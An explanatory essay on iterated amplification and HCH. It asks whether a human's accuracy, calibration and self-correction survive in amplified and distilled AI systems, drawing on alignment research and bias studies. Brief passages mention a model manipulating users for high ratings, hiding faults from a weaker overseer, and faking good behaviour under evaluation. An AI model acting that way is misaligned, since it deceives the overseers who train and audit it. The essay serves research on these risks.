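# Does amplified human reasoning keep the good epistemic properties of the humans it imitates?

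## How copies of one human's reasoning are combined and imitated

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no person could do, or even check, alone. A person answers questions with the help of many copies of an AI model. Engineers then train a new model to reproduce the team's answers, and the cycle repeats with the new model as the assistant. Paul Christiano, who worked on the idea at OpenAI, wanted the final model to approximate an enormous team of copies of one person. This method and several related proposals rest on the hope that a system made of one person's reasoning will reason well if the person does. The hope concerns epistemic properties, meaning how accurate and consistent a reasoner's beliefs are, whether stated confidence matches how often those beliefs turn out true, and how readily the reasoner corrects mistakes.

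A learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In Go, a program can compute one, and for labelling photographs, a person can supply the right labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system, where one person can neither do the job nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. The designers could wait to see how the transit system performs, but each data point would take ten years to arrive. They could also train on a proxy, such as the satisfaction that users report, but the learning system might then manipulate users into giving high ratings.

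People can still judge small pieces of such tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a large computer network. Nobody can oversee every detail, but a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A person can also tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Amplification is an attempt to build the missing training signal from these small judgments.

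### Considered judgment

The definition of considered judgment came before the training method. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano asked what it would mean for a machine to return the "right" answer to any question, and he answered by describing a person in very favourable conditions. The person has a few days to work on a question, with a computer, experiments and friends to talk to. The person also has an oracle that accepts any other question and immediately returns the same person's considered judgment about it, which is the answer the person would have given if the whole procedure had started with that question.

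This is circular, but the circle has an exact form. Let J be a function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let R[J] be the function that takes a question and returns what the person writes after a few days of work with J on call. Then J reflects the person's considered judgment when

J = R[J]

In other words, the person can consult J about anything, reflect for days, and still give the same answers as J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J may answer partly at random, but there may be more than one.

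Under this definition, even a mediocre chess player could give perfect verdicts on positions. Asked whether white wins from some position, the player lists white's possible moves and asks the oracle about the position after each. If any of those positions is a win for white, so is the original. The oracle's answers come from the same procedure, repeated until it reaches checkmates that anyone who knows the rules can recognize. Draws require some care because positions can repeat, and a player who forgets this might accept any answer for a position in the loop.

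Christiano saw two problems with the definition. First, it can help only people above some threshold of competence, since a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He thought adults were probably above that threshold. Second, there could be a "virus", an answer that leads whoever reads it to give the same answer to any question they are considering. A J that always returns the virus satisfies the equation. He thought this extreme case unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly, but he worried more about milder versions.

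The essay already uses imitation, with a powerful predictor standing in for the person and guessing what they would answer. One time in a hundred, the person does the work, and the result goes into the log the predictor learns from. Christiano saw that the choice of practice questions matters a great deal. Nearly every random gigabyte file is gibberish, so a predictor could do well on random questions and fail on every meaningful one. His remedy was to draw practice questions from the kinds that come up while the system is answering other questions.

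### HCH, weak and strong

Christiano gave the idea its present name, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), in a post of the same title, which he first published on 29 January 2016 and posted again in November 2018. In the post, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called HCH the best precise specification he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems.

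Suppose the person is deciding where to buy a house. There are hundreds of acceptable cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety, walkability, price per square foot and things to do in the evening. Researching all of this alone would take the buyer decades. In HCH, the buyer delegates the work to copies of themselves. A copy at the bottom of the tree examines one feature of one neighbourhood and reports. A copy above reads all the reports on that neighbourhood and forms an overall view. Other copies compare neighbourhoods two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, and the copy at the top makes the decision. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features, this takes 120,000 reports, 6,000 overall views and 5,999 comparisons. Every copy has the buyer's own tastes, and none has to hold more than a page or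 so in mind.

The arrangement works only if the person uses it sensibly. A reader of Christiano's post asked how the recursion stops, and another, Vaniver, replied that it doesn't if Hugh just passes each question on. Hugh has to answer what he can and split the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask about each separately. The copy working on the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and eventually some copy sees a proof and sends it up. When the questions form loops, HCH, like considered judgment, can have several solutions. Christiano accepted this in the same discussion and said that ruling out the bad ones would take work. Consulting copies also doesn't supply missing facts. For example, a person who lacks the data to work out the mass of Mars can't learn it by asking copies who lack the same data.

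Nobody knows how far such a tree could get. Christiano was asked about one with ten levels, in which each copy makes ten queries and thinks for a day, for a total of roughly a billion days of work. He estimated that it could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, at least if the copies could pass each other pointers, and noted that most people were less optimistic. The questioner replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

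The two versions of HCH differ partly in their use of pointers, which are short labels that stand for larger bodies of data. *Epistemology of HCH* (Shimi, 2021) notes that Christiano's original definition is now called weak HCH. In weak HCH, a copy sends a question in plain text and gets an answer in plain text, and one person must be able to read each message. That rules out some very simple jobs. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how people split up tasks, considers workers who have fifteen minutes each and so couldn't even be given a list of a million items to sort. Strong HCH allows pointers. A copy can pass a pointer along unopened, or open it and find a small amount of text with further pointers inside. Strong HCH also lets a copy ask follow-up questions of the copies below it, while weak HCH allows a single exchange. Writers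 often say just "HCH", and Christiano's later uses generally mean the strong version.

Evan Hubinger formalised the difference in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He replaced the human with an idealised problem-solver whose working time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Each copy performs one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and passes the resulting state to the next copy. In weak HCH the machine's entire memory must fit in a message, so this strategy can solve the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With pointers the memory can grow without limit, and the copies can carry out any computation that eventually halts. These results are lower bounds, and a follow-up in July 2020 raised the bound for weak HCH to problems solvable in exponential time. The proofs also assume that the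 copies never make mistakes, so they show what the structure permits but are a poor guide to what a tree of real people would achieve.

### The amplify-and-distil loop

Nobody can build an infinite tree of copies who answer instantly, so iterated amplification replaces the copies with a learned model and adds layers to the tree one at a time.

A single step of amplification can be very modest. In Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019), a person works with a question-answering system on a question the system can't answer alone, which is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The person, who has twenty seconds, asks the system how to quantify solubility and then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. The system answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and the person replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

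Call the human H and the model A, and write Amplify(H, A) for H working with many copies of A. Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), gives a loop that runs as follows:

1. Start with an untrained A. Its answers are useless, so H ignores them and works alone.
2. Let H answer questions while delegating parts of them to copies of A. This is Amplify(H, A), which is slow and expensive but better than A by itself.
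3. Distil: train a fast new model to give the team's answers directly, and let this model be the new A.
4. Go back to step 2 with the improved assistants.

H remains an ordinary person throughout, and only the assistants improve. Cotra compares the scheme with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, in which a neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses those suggestions to find better moves, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. But the rules of Go provide an outside standard by determining who wins, whereas in amplification a good answer is defined only by how H splits questions and combines answers.

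Cotra presents Christiano's scheme as an attempt to avoid a trade-off. A system that closely imitates a person is relatively safe but only about as capable as that person, while a system that freely pursues a reward can become far more capable than people in ways they didn't intend. Repeatedly imitating a team that keeps improving might provide some of the safety and some of the capability. In her example, the first model already performs at nearly human level. A commenter on the post calls this misleading and reports that Christiano said he would probably correct it, so the early assistants are better thought of as much weaker than H.

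Christiano and colleagues built a small version in 2018. Because H's time is scarce, a second model learns to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what H would conclude from the replies. This model then works with copies of A to produce most of the training answers. The person's reasoning is therefore imitated twice, first when the second model learns H's decisions and again when A learns the answers that model and the copies of A produce together. On five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, A learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The method needed 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. A hand-written algorithm played the part of H, so the result is good evidence that the loop can be stable but no evidence about human reasoning, as the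 researchers made clear.

HCH is the limit of this loop. After one round A imitates H alone, after two it imitates H with assistants who imitate H, and each further round adds a level. According to Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, training by imitation tends towards HCH but would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. If engineers reward A for answers that H rates highly, the target is instead what Christiano called max-HCH.

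Two closely related methods also appeared in 2018. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. In November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) set out a research programme that includes recursive reward modeling, in which trained agents help a person evaluate the next agent's work.

Some current practices look much like amplification. Teams of AI agents divide a job among copies of one model, and people use AI assistants to review work they could not get through unaided. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* defines amplification as enhancing the abilities of an overseer, human or AI, and both practices fit that definition. They only partly resemble Christiano's scheme, because the model behind an agent team may not have been trained to imitate any particular person's reasoning,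 and assisted review becomes iterated amplification only when people use its results to train the next generation of assistants.

### A long-lived thinker, HCH and a trained model

Discussions of these ideas easily confuse a person who thinks for a very long time, HCH, and a model that approximates HCH. The house example adds to the confusion because a patient buyer and a tree of copies might well choose the same street.

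A person who thinks for ten thousand years has one continuous memory, so she can spend a year learning calculus and use it from then on. A copy inside HCH has an hour or a day, and whatever it has understood but not written down is lost once it answers. Christiano's example is writing a good textbook on general relativity when H has never met calculus and lasts a single day. Perhaps no copy could understand the theory in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, who together write correct sentences about something none of them grasps. Christiano called this a hard problem. Supporters of HCH don't strictly need it to be equivalent to the long-lived thinker, since a large enough team that matched an expert would do for most purposes, but the claim that a team could match an expert needs its own support. The long-lived thinker is also not a safe standard of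 good judgment, because ten thousand years might change her in ways she would not now endorse.

The trained model is a finite network that has learned to predict answers to some range of questions, and it contains no tree. Christiano and colleagues say that the hierarchy is discarded after training and that the model may solve a problem in a totally different way from the human's decomposition, for instance by using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They regard this as an advantage, because working through the pieces separately can be very inefficient. But it also means that sound reasoning in HCH doesn't establish that the model reasons soundly, even where the two give the same answer. The model is also not a direct forecast of what HCH would say. *Humans Consulting HCH* distinguishes a direct prediction of ideal HCH from a system that predicts what a human would say after consulting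 that same system. The second is easier to build but will generally predict worse, because the human in the prediction consults the system's own imperfect predictions.

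## The claim that good reasoning carries over, and the argument for it

A trained model differs from both the person it learned from and the tree of copies, so its builders need a reason to expect it to share the person's good qualities. The reason they usually give is that if the human in the system has a desirable property P, the amplified system should have P as well. This idea has no standard name or wording, so we call it the inheritance principle here. P could be accuracy on some class of questions, calibration (the match between confidence and truth), or a habit of rechecking one's work for mistakes.

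Christiano gave an early version of the claim in *Humans Consulting HCH*. He hoped that, in the best case, practical approximations of HCH would be aligned with the person's enlightened judgment, "at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise". He thought it unclear whether such a system would continue to reflect the person's judgment. He also saw a trade-off in trying to ensure that it would, because a guarded person produces a system that is more likely to serve their interests but can do less.

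By March 2017 he had an inductive version of the argument. He claimed that every agent in the amplify-and-distil loop would be benign, which roughly means that none picks up aims of its own. He called this "plausible by induction" but said he had not formalised it. He gave a chance of perhaps as high as 50% that the whole strategy could eventually produce benign agents as good as any others.

Both statements concern what a system is trying to do. Christiano did not promise that they extend to how well it forms beliefs. In his comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), he wrote that the method "isn't really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes", only to avoid intentional catastrophic actions. Iterated amplification could therefore succeed by his standard even if accuracy or calibration failed to carry over. But success by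 that standard isn't completely independent of accuracy and calibration, because the amplified system also has to judge the next model's work, and its good intentions are not much protection if it judges poorly.

### Three readings, and two meanings of "should"

Suppose the person never reports a figure without checking where it came from. The inheritance principle could then mean any of three things.

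- **Copy reading:** every copy in the tree checks the source of the figures it reports.
- **Tree reading:** the answer at the top of the tree rests on figures that somebody has traced to a sound source.
- **Training reading:** after every round of distillation, the new model still gives only figures it has good grounds for.

The copy reading can be true even if the tree reading is false, because each copy might check its figures only by confirming with the copy below that it reported them. The tree reading also doesn't guarantee the training reading, since a model trained on thousands of well-sourced answers may learn to write something that only looks like a source.

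In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra gives an example in which each copy of the first model keeps making each decision as a human assistant would. For that reason, she writes, "we can hope" that the person and the copies together stay aligned. Later she lists properties that seem necessary, though probably not sufficient, for the method to work, and one is that amplification robustly preserves alignment. This design requirement is logically weaker than her earlier, cautious prediction. It is met if some way of combining the copies preserves alignment, while the prediction is about the way the engineers actually choose.

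"Should" can reasonably be read as a prediction or as a requirement. A single amplified system without P counts against the prediction, but under the requirement it means the engineers need to try a different arrangement. The requirement is not evidence that P carries over, even if the method needs it to.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

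1. The human has P.
2. A model that imitates the human has P.
3. A system that combines reasoners with P has P.
4. A model distilled from a system with P has P.
5. Therefore every later system has P.

The argument is valid. The first model has P, so the human working with many copies of it has P, so the model distilled from that team has P, and so on for any number of rounds. But the premises about combining and distilling have to hold in every round, including those in which the assistants are far more capable than the person directing them, and success in the first three rounds is direct evidence only about those rounds.

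| Premise | What would make it false | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The human has P | The person makes the same mistake every time | Accuracy when the same reasoner is consulted many times |
| The imitation has P | The model copies the person's answers without the habits behind them | What a trained model copies from human reasoning |
| Combining reasoners with P gives a system with P | Errors add up, knowledge disappears when a question is split, answers conflict, or a bad argument spreads | Accuracy when the same reasoner is consulted many times; Knowledge lost when a question is split into parts; Consistency and calibration of the combined system; Self-correction and resistance to misleading arguments |
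| Distillation keeps P | The new model reaches its answers another way, and its teacher can't tell | What a trained model copies from human reasoning; Whether the combined system can understand a stronger reasoner |

The opening premise depends on which person is selected and what instructions they follow, so different instructions could remove P. Hubinger argues that whether HCH is aligned depends heavily on which people are in the tree and on their policy, meaning how they respond to whatever question reaches them. He finds this somewhat reassuring because designers can control what those people do. He also notes that only the sort of person who would supply the training data needs to be able to break hard tasks into easier ones, not an arbitrary untrained person.

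Zhu (2018) suggests that some people may have passed a threshold of rationality beyond which long thought, without adversarial pressure, would lead them only to correct conclusions. Christiano accepted Zhu's document, *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, as a reasonable account of his views.

One critic of HCH complained that whenever somebody points out a problem, a defender replies that the humans in the tree can just do such-and-such to avoid it. After enough of these replies, the critic said, there must be a long unwritten list of things the humans have to do, and nobody can evaluate the scheme without seeing it. The complaint seems fair to me when applied to the argument's first premise, which has no definite content until somebody writes the instructions down.

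### From good parts to a good whole

A wall built entirely of red bricks is red, but a wall built of two-kilogram bricks weighs much more than two kilograms. The inference from the bricks to the wall has the same form in both cases, so logic alone isn't enough to determine when it is safe. That depends on the property and on how the parts fit together.

Some epistemic properties carry over from the copies to the tree, and others don't. Ignorance does, as in the example of the mass of Mars. But the tree can contradict itself even when each copy's views are consistent, just as a committee of consistent members can when it votes on related questions. And even if every copy can explain its own answer, there may be nobody who can explain the tree's.

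Zhu gives an example of competent parts producing a bad result. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing video views as a subgoal, and a second group pursues this subgoal without understanding its purpose, so it counts each view three times. Recorded views triple, but revenue does not change. The first group may well be right that views and revenue tend to rise together, and the second group did increase the number it was given, but anyone at the top who relies on that number will believe the plan is working.

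An obvious remedy is to send the purpose along with the task. In the discussion under Wei Dai's 2018 post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano says that a copy should never ask for the fastest way to make the user toast. It might instead ask for a fast way and its pros and cons, with both worked out at the same time. He expected this to require a bigger tree to perform as well.

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong doubted that the remedy could be sufficient. An agent driving someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether it can run over a pigeon, which depends on whether the bird is common or the last of its kind. Such an agent needs either the full context or instructions that cover every trade-off it might meet. But giving every agent the full context defeats the purpose of dividing the work, which was to let each agent do a small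 job safely while only the top one considers the whole task.

Christiano told Dai that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned" and that his hope of preserving alignment by induction rested on an argument that "isn't trivial". Puzzled, Dai asked why the human should be called aligned and the AI unaligned when the AI goes wrong because of a misunderstanding it got from the human. After thinking for long enough, the human would go wrong in the same way. Christiano answered that a long computation can be unaligned even when the person carrying it out is aligned, for the same reason that an organization of aligned agents can be. He saw two ways forward, either demanding more of each agent than alignment or changing how the agents work together.

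Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed the same point harder. He held that the general assumption has a counterexample and asked for a narrower one, perhaps with extra premises, that was actually true. Christiano's answer was that his case had never rested on good parts making a good whole. In his view, a system turns against its user only when some specific pressure pushes it that way. He named three such pressures:

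- people in the tree may optimise hard for some goal in order to stay competitive;
- ideas may spread through the tree because they are good at spreading;
- a person may sometimes start pursuing harmful goals, at random or in unusual situations.

His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such pressure, combine them without adding any, and repeat.

This argument is better than the one about parts and wholes, but it supports much less when P is an epistemic property. A system may work against its user only if something pushes it to, but mistakes don't require that. If one copy misreads a row of a table and passes the figure up, the final answer can be wrong even though no copy intended harm. The premise about combining reasoners therefore needs separate support for each epistemic property, such as accuracy or calibration.

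### Losses over many rounds

Suppose that each round of amplification and distillation keeps P with probability 0.99, and that a system which loses P never gets it back. The probability that P survives n rounds is then

0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 0.90 after 10 rounds, 0.50 after 69 and 0.37 after 100. To have a 90% chance of keeping P through 100 rounds, the engineers would have to keep the failure rate at or below about one in a thousand per round.

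Christiano noted in 2017 that things could be worse than this, because the probability of error might grow exponentially with each round. For example, if each agent fails once in a million times, and an amplified system consults ten agents and fails if any of them does, the system will fail about once in a hundred thousand times. If distillation copies that failure rate and nothing reduces it, after about six rounds the system will usually fail.

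He proposed strengthening the amplification step so that the combined system would be more reliable than the agents in it. Zhu describes the aim as taking agents that are right, say, 80% of the time and combining them into a system that is right as often as anyone wants. This works only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

According to Zhu, imitation mainly gets the new model started, and most of the assurance comes from further training, so the worry about a hundred rounds is wrong to treat each model as just a copy of a copy. During this training, the amplified system rewards the model for good work, questions it about its reasoning, and occasionally audits an answer in great depth, with a severe penalty for anything subversive. The auditor should have the advantage, because the engineers train the new model to be stronger than the old one but weaker than the old one's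 amplified team.

If audits can restore P, the arithmetic changes a great deal. Keep the 1% chance of losing P in each round, and let a system that has lost it recover with probability r in the next. In the long run, the chance of having P at any given time settles at

r / (r + 0.01)

If r is 0.5, this is about 0.98, and the chance stays there however many rounds follow. If r is 0.01, this is 0.5, and the chance has already fallen to about 0.57 after a hundred rounds.

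So the reply depends on r, which may be low just when it matters. The auditor is a person working with copies of the previous model, so if that model has become overconfident, the auditor is more likely to pass an overconfident successor. Hubinger adds that a new model could become more capable than the system it learned from by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and that even a stronger overseer might miss a fault if hiding it is easier than finding it. Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees that a model's explanations match its actual reasoning, and calls getting understandable descriptions of arbitrary reasoning a major open problem.

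Zhu also accepts that a chain of well-meaning delegates a hundred layers long would by default end up with a badly distorted idea of what the user wants. Christiano therefore hopes to carry corrigibility through the chain, which combines good intentions with strong caution about whether one is really helping. He expects corrigibility to reinforce itself.

### New tasks and new powers

Armstrong's main objection would stand even if nothing ever got lost. He argued that alignment nearly always comes with conditions. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't affect which messages people send or receive. A question-answering system is aligned as long as it stays contained. Let T[n] be the tasks that the model A[n] works on, and let O[n] be the options open to it. Armstrong agreed that some process could probably ensure the following:

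If A[n] is aligned on T[n] with options O[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n] with options O[n].

But another round is meant to give A[n+1] harder tasks and more options, so the method needs alignment on T[n+1] with O[n+1]. The statement above doesn't cover that case.

The objection applies almost unchanged to epistemic properties. Suppose a model is well calibrated on questions a person can settle in an hour, and its successor is equally well calibrated on them. We would still know nothing about the successor's calibration on questions that would take a person ten years, which are the ones it was built to answer. One of Armstrong's readers gave the example of an AI that uses one watt of power and needs ten times more after each improvement. Nobody would have cause to notice the problem for several rounds, but after ten the AI would need ten gigawatts.

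Armstrong returned to the subject in September 2018, after a discussion in which Christiano confirmed that he meant something stronger than good behaviour. An agent may behave well only because it lacks the power to do otherwise. An aligned agent in Christiano's sense takes no unaligned actions and judges its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's own ability to preserve it, and so on up the chain. Armstrong accepted that this definition makes the induction work but found it far less intuitive than the picture of one nice agent checking the next.

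He expected one of four outcomes for any such definition. It might not carry over at all. It might already contain a full account of what people value, which would make the induction unnecessary. It might carry over but be too narrow to ensure a good result. Or it might carry over and work, but need only one or two rounds. He thought each of the first three was more likely than the last. A commenter replied that this fits agents that maximise some simple goal better than agents that know they don't know what people want, and so ask. Such agents might go through many useful rounds.

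In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) examined how developers could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They concluded that amplification probably preserves safety properties only up to a point. People might still trust a friend whose thinking ran twice as fast, but it is hard to predict what a hundredfold speed-up would do to anyone. They would be more confident if the speed-up were gradual, from twice the speed to five times and eventually to a hundred, with evidence at every step that the system is not faking good behaviour. They rated such arguments as moderately strong at best and noted that amplification arguments had not yet been tested empirically.

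The gradual route answers part of Armstrong's objection, since each step brings only slightly new tasks. But another of his readers pointed out that smaller steps mean more of them, and each is another chance to fail. Reaching a hundredfold speed-up by doubling takes seven rounds, while reaching it by gains of 10% takes forty-nine. Each small step would have to be about seven times less likely to lose P to keep the overall risk the same. Also, the check that Clymer and colleagues have in mind tests for deception, and a sincere system could pass it while being wrong about many things. Accuracy and calibration would need separate tests at each step, on questions whose answers somebody can find out.

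### "A human thinking for a long time"

People who write about HCH often treat it as roughly equivalent to one person thinking for a very long time. If they were right, much of the difficulty of inferring that the whole reasons well because its parts do would go away, since there would in effect be only one reasoner. In an online discussion, a critic asked where this idea came from, saw no reason to expect HCH to work that way, and compared it to an infinite bureaucracy.

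The discussion had begun with a business owner who can't write a good contract but could after a year of studying the relevant law. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said the hope was that a team of 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the untrained owner would draft a contract as good as an expert's. When asked about the equivalence between such a team and one person thinking for a long time, he said he didn't really know where he had picked it up, and guessed that it came from long comment threads between Christiano and others. He didn't think it had to be literally true, since a team that matched an expert would be enough, and he regarded the long-thinking person as mostly an aid to intuition.

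Cotra answered with the example of choosing a house, and agreed when the critic said that this assumes problems can be divided. She was thinking of the problem of judging how good an AI's proposed action is. Christiano said that if all goes well, one can think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time, but that nobody knows whether it will. Adam Shimi, who wrote *Epistemology of HCH*, traced the idea to Christiano's early posts. He contrasted HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that defines its target directly by the properties it should have, such as matching what people would decide after long thought. HCH is easier to specify as a procedure, but its supporters have to argue that it has those properties.

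The critic was right that nobody had shown the equivalence, and nobody who replied claimed otherwise. Shah's weaker claim is more plausible and would be enough for many uses, but it concerns only capability. An owner who had spent a year on contract law would know which clauses a court might throw out and how worried to be about the contract as a whole. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ copies might know how sure to be about one clause, but the team would still need a way to combine those separate doubts into a sensible degree of confidence in the whole contract.

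## What a trained model copies from human reasoning

The 2¹⁰⁰ business owners in Shah's example are exact copies of one person, but a real tree would contain models trained on the owner's answers. The argument for inheritance therefore needs its second premise, that a model which imitates a person has that person's good qualities. Whether it does depends on what the model imitates.

A model imitates a person's outputs when it gives the same answers. It imitates written reasoning when it also produces the steps the person would write down. It imitates the underlying process when it reaches its answers the way the person does, so that the same evidence would change its answers. Engineers can train a model to match records of people's answers and some of their written steps. Nobody has a full record of a person's thinking, so a model will learn the process only if matching the available records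 happens to require it.

A model trained to imitate human reasoning often doesn't keep the human's good epistemic properties. Suppose a clerk answers questions about leap years from 1901 to 2099. The clerk knows that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. A model that checks only for divisibility by 4 will give the same answer as the clerk for all 199 years, including 2000. Its written reasoning may match too, because a clerk asked about 2024 will probably just write that it is divisible by 4. But unlike the clerk, the model will wrongly classify 2100 as a leap year, because it doesn't check the exception for century years.

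More examples from the same two centuries would not have helped, because the model already made no errors on them. The engineers needed to think of testing it on 1900 or 2100. That is easy with leap years, but people want amplified systems to answer questions that nobody has answered yet, and for those questions the engineers may not know which cases would distinguish the clerk's rule from the shortcut.

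Many epistemic properties belong to the process of reasoning. A well-calibrated clerk writes "I'm fairly sure" when the evidence is fairly good. A model could learn to write the phrase where clerks usually write it, without weighing the evidence, and on familiar questions its answers would look the same as the clerk's.

### Human biases in language models

Cognitive biases are a useful test of what models copy from people, because psychologists have long measured them and a single question rarely reveals them. In anchoring, for example, people who have just seen a high number tend to give higher estimates, even when the number is irrelevant.

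A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection by many writers, which is called pretraining. It is then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of instructions and good responses. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to find out which stage gives models their biases. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They used three random seeds for each pairing of model and data, then measured 32 biases in each of the twelve resulting models.

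Each measurement compares the model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, the neutral version is a question about what share of a budget the model would allocate, and the other version begins with a question about whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers is converted to a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if the model leans the way people do and negative if it leans the other way.

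Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how cleanly models fall into groups, with a maximum of 1, grouping them by pretraining scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014, so even the grouping by pretraining was loose. The researchers saw the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

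The scores before fine-tuning make the results harder to interpret. Belief bias, which appears in two rows of the table below, is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes.

| Bias | OLMo before fine-tuning | OLMo after | T5 before fine-tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
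| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The models show almost no bias before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning then reveals. That fits the grouping result, but nobody has observed the latent bias directly, and a model might score near zero only because it can barely follow instructions. The table also shows that OLMo ended up leaning the opposite way from people on two of the three measures, so models don't simply copy human biases.

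In iterated amplification, the chosen human's answers would normally be used in fine-tuning. If pretraining has the larger influence, a careful person's examples would only slightly change habits the model learned from millions of other writers. Some biases nearly vanished with one random seed and were large with another, so two models that learn from the same careful person could differ in how biased they are. But neither instruction dataset was designed to teach careful reasoning. One combines more than a thousand language tasks, and the other consists of conversations between users and assistants. Data designed to teach good habits might do better. Both models tested are also small by current standards.

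Good habits may also be rare in text. A person who checks the source of a figure usually writes down the figure but not the check. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data.

Models can also show human biases more strongly than people do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. People often show omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. According to PsyPost's *New research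 reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed it more strongly.

The models also had a bias that the people lacked. In a second study, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that the choice stayed the same but "yes" and "no" changed places. The models' decisions shifted with the wording, while people's stayed fairly stable. A model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should I tell my roommate?" and to "Should I keep it from my roommate?" The researchers found both biases again in a third study of everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?"

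If P is the property of giving the same verdict when only the wording changes, the people roughly had P and the models did not. This is an imperfect counterexample to the premise, because the models had not learned from these particular people and had been trained as chatbots as well as on human text. The comparison can't show which kind of training produced the fault.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up. This is a reason to distrust exact figures in this area, including estimates of how large a model's omission bias is. The sensitivity to labels doesn't support the premise, because a person whose verdicts depended on such labels would be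 a poor reasoner.

### Which errors imitation removes

A model can also be better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game, with no rules or picture of the board. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

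The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, well above any player they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the best of those players.

The explanation depends on how a model picks its moves. Suppose there are k players, and let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. A model that imitates the whole group perfectly will choose moves with the average probability

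f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

The model's expected result is then the average of the players' expected results, so a model that imitates them perfectly can't do better on average than the best player. But engineers can change a model's temperature, which controls how strongly it favours the most likely move. At temperature 1 it plays each move as often as the group would, and near 0 it almost always plays the group's most popular move. The models in the experiment improved only when the researchers lowered the temperature.

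For example, suppose 60% of players find the best move in a position and the other 40% divide evenly among four bad ones. A model that imitates them faithfully blunders 40% of the time, but at very low temperature it never does. If 60% of players instead choose the same bad move and only 40% find the best one, the model at low temperature plays the bad move every time.

So imitation at low temperature removes scattered errors and reinforces shared ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the gain came mostly from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder. They suggest that the third model failed to improve because a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000, whereas a player rated 1000 may be much like one rated 1500 who makes random slips. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied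 less in the data with higher rating limits, so there was less noise to remove.

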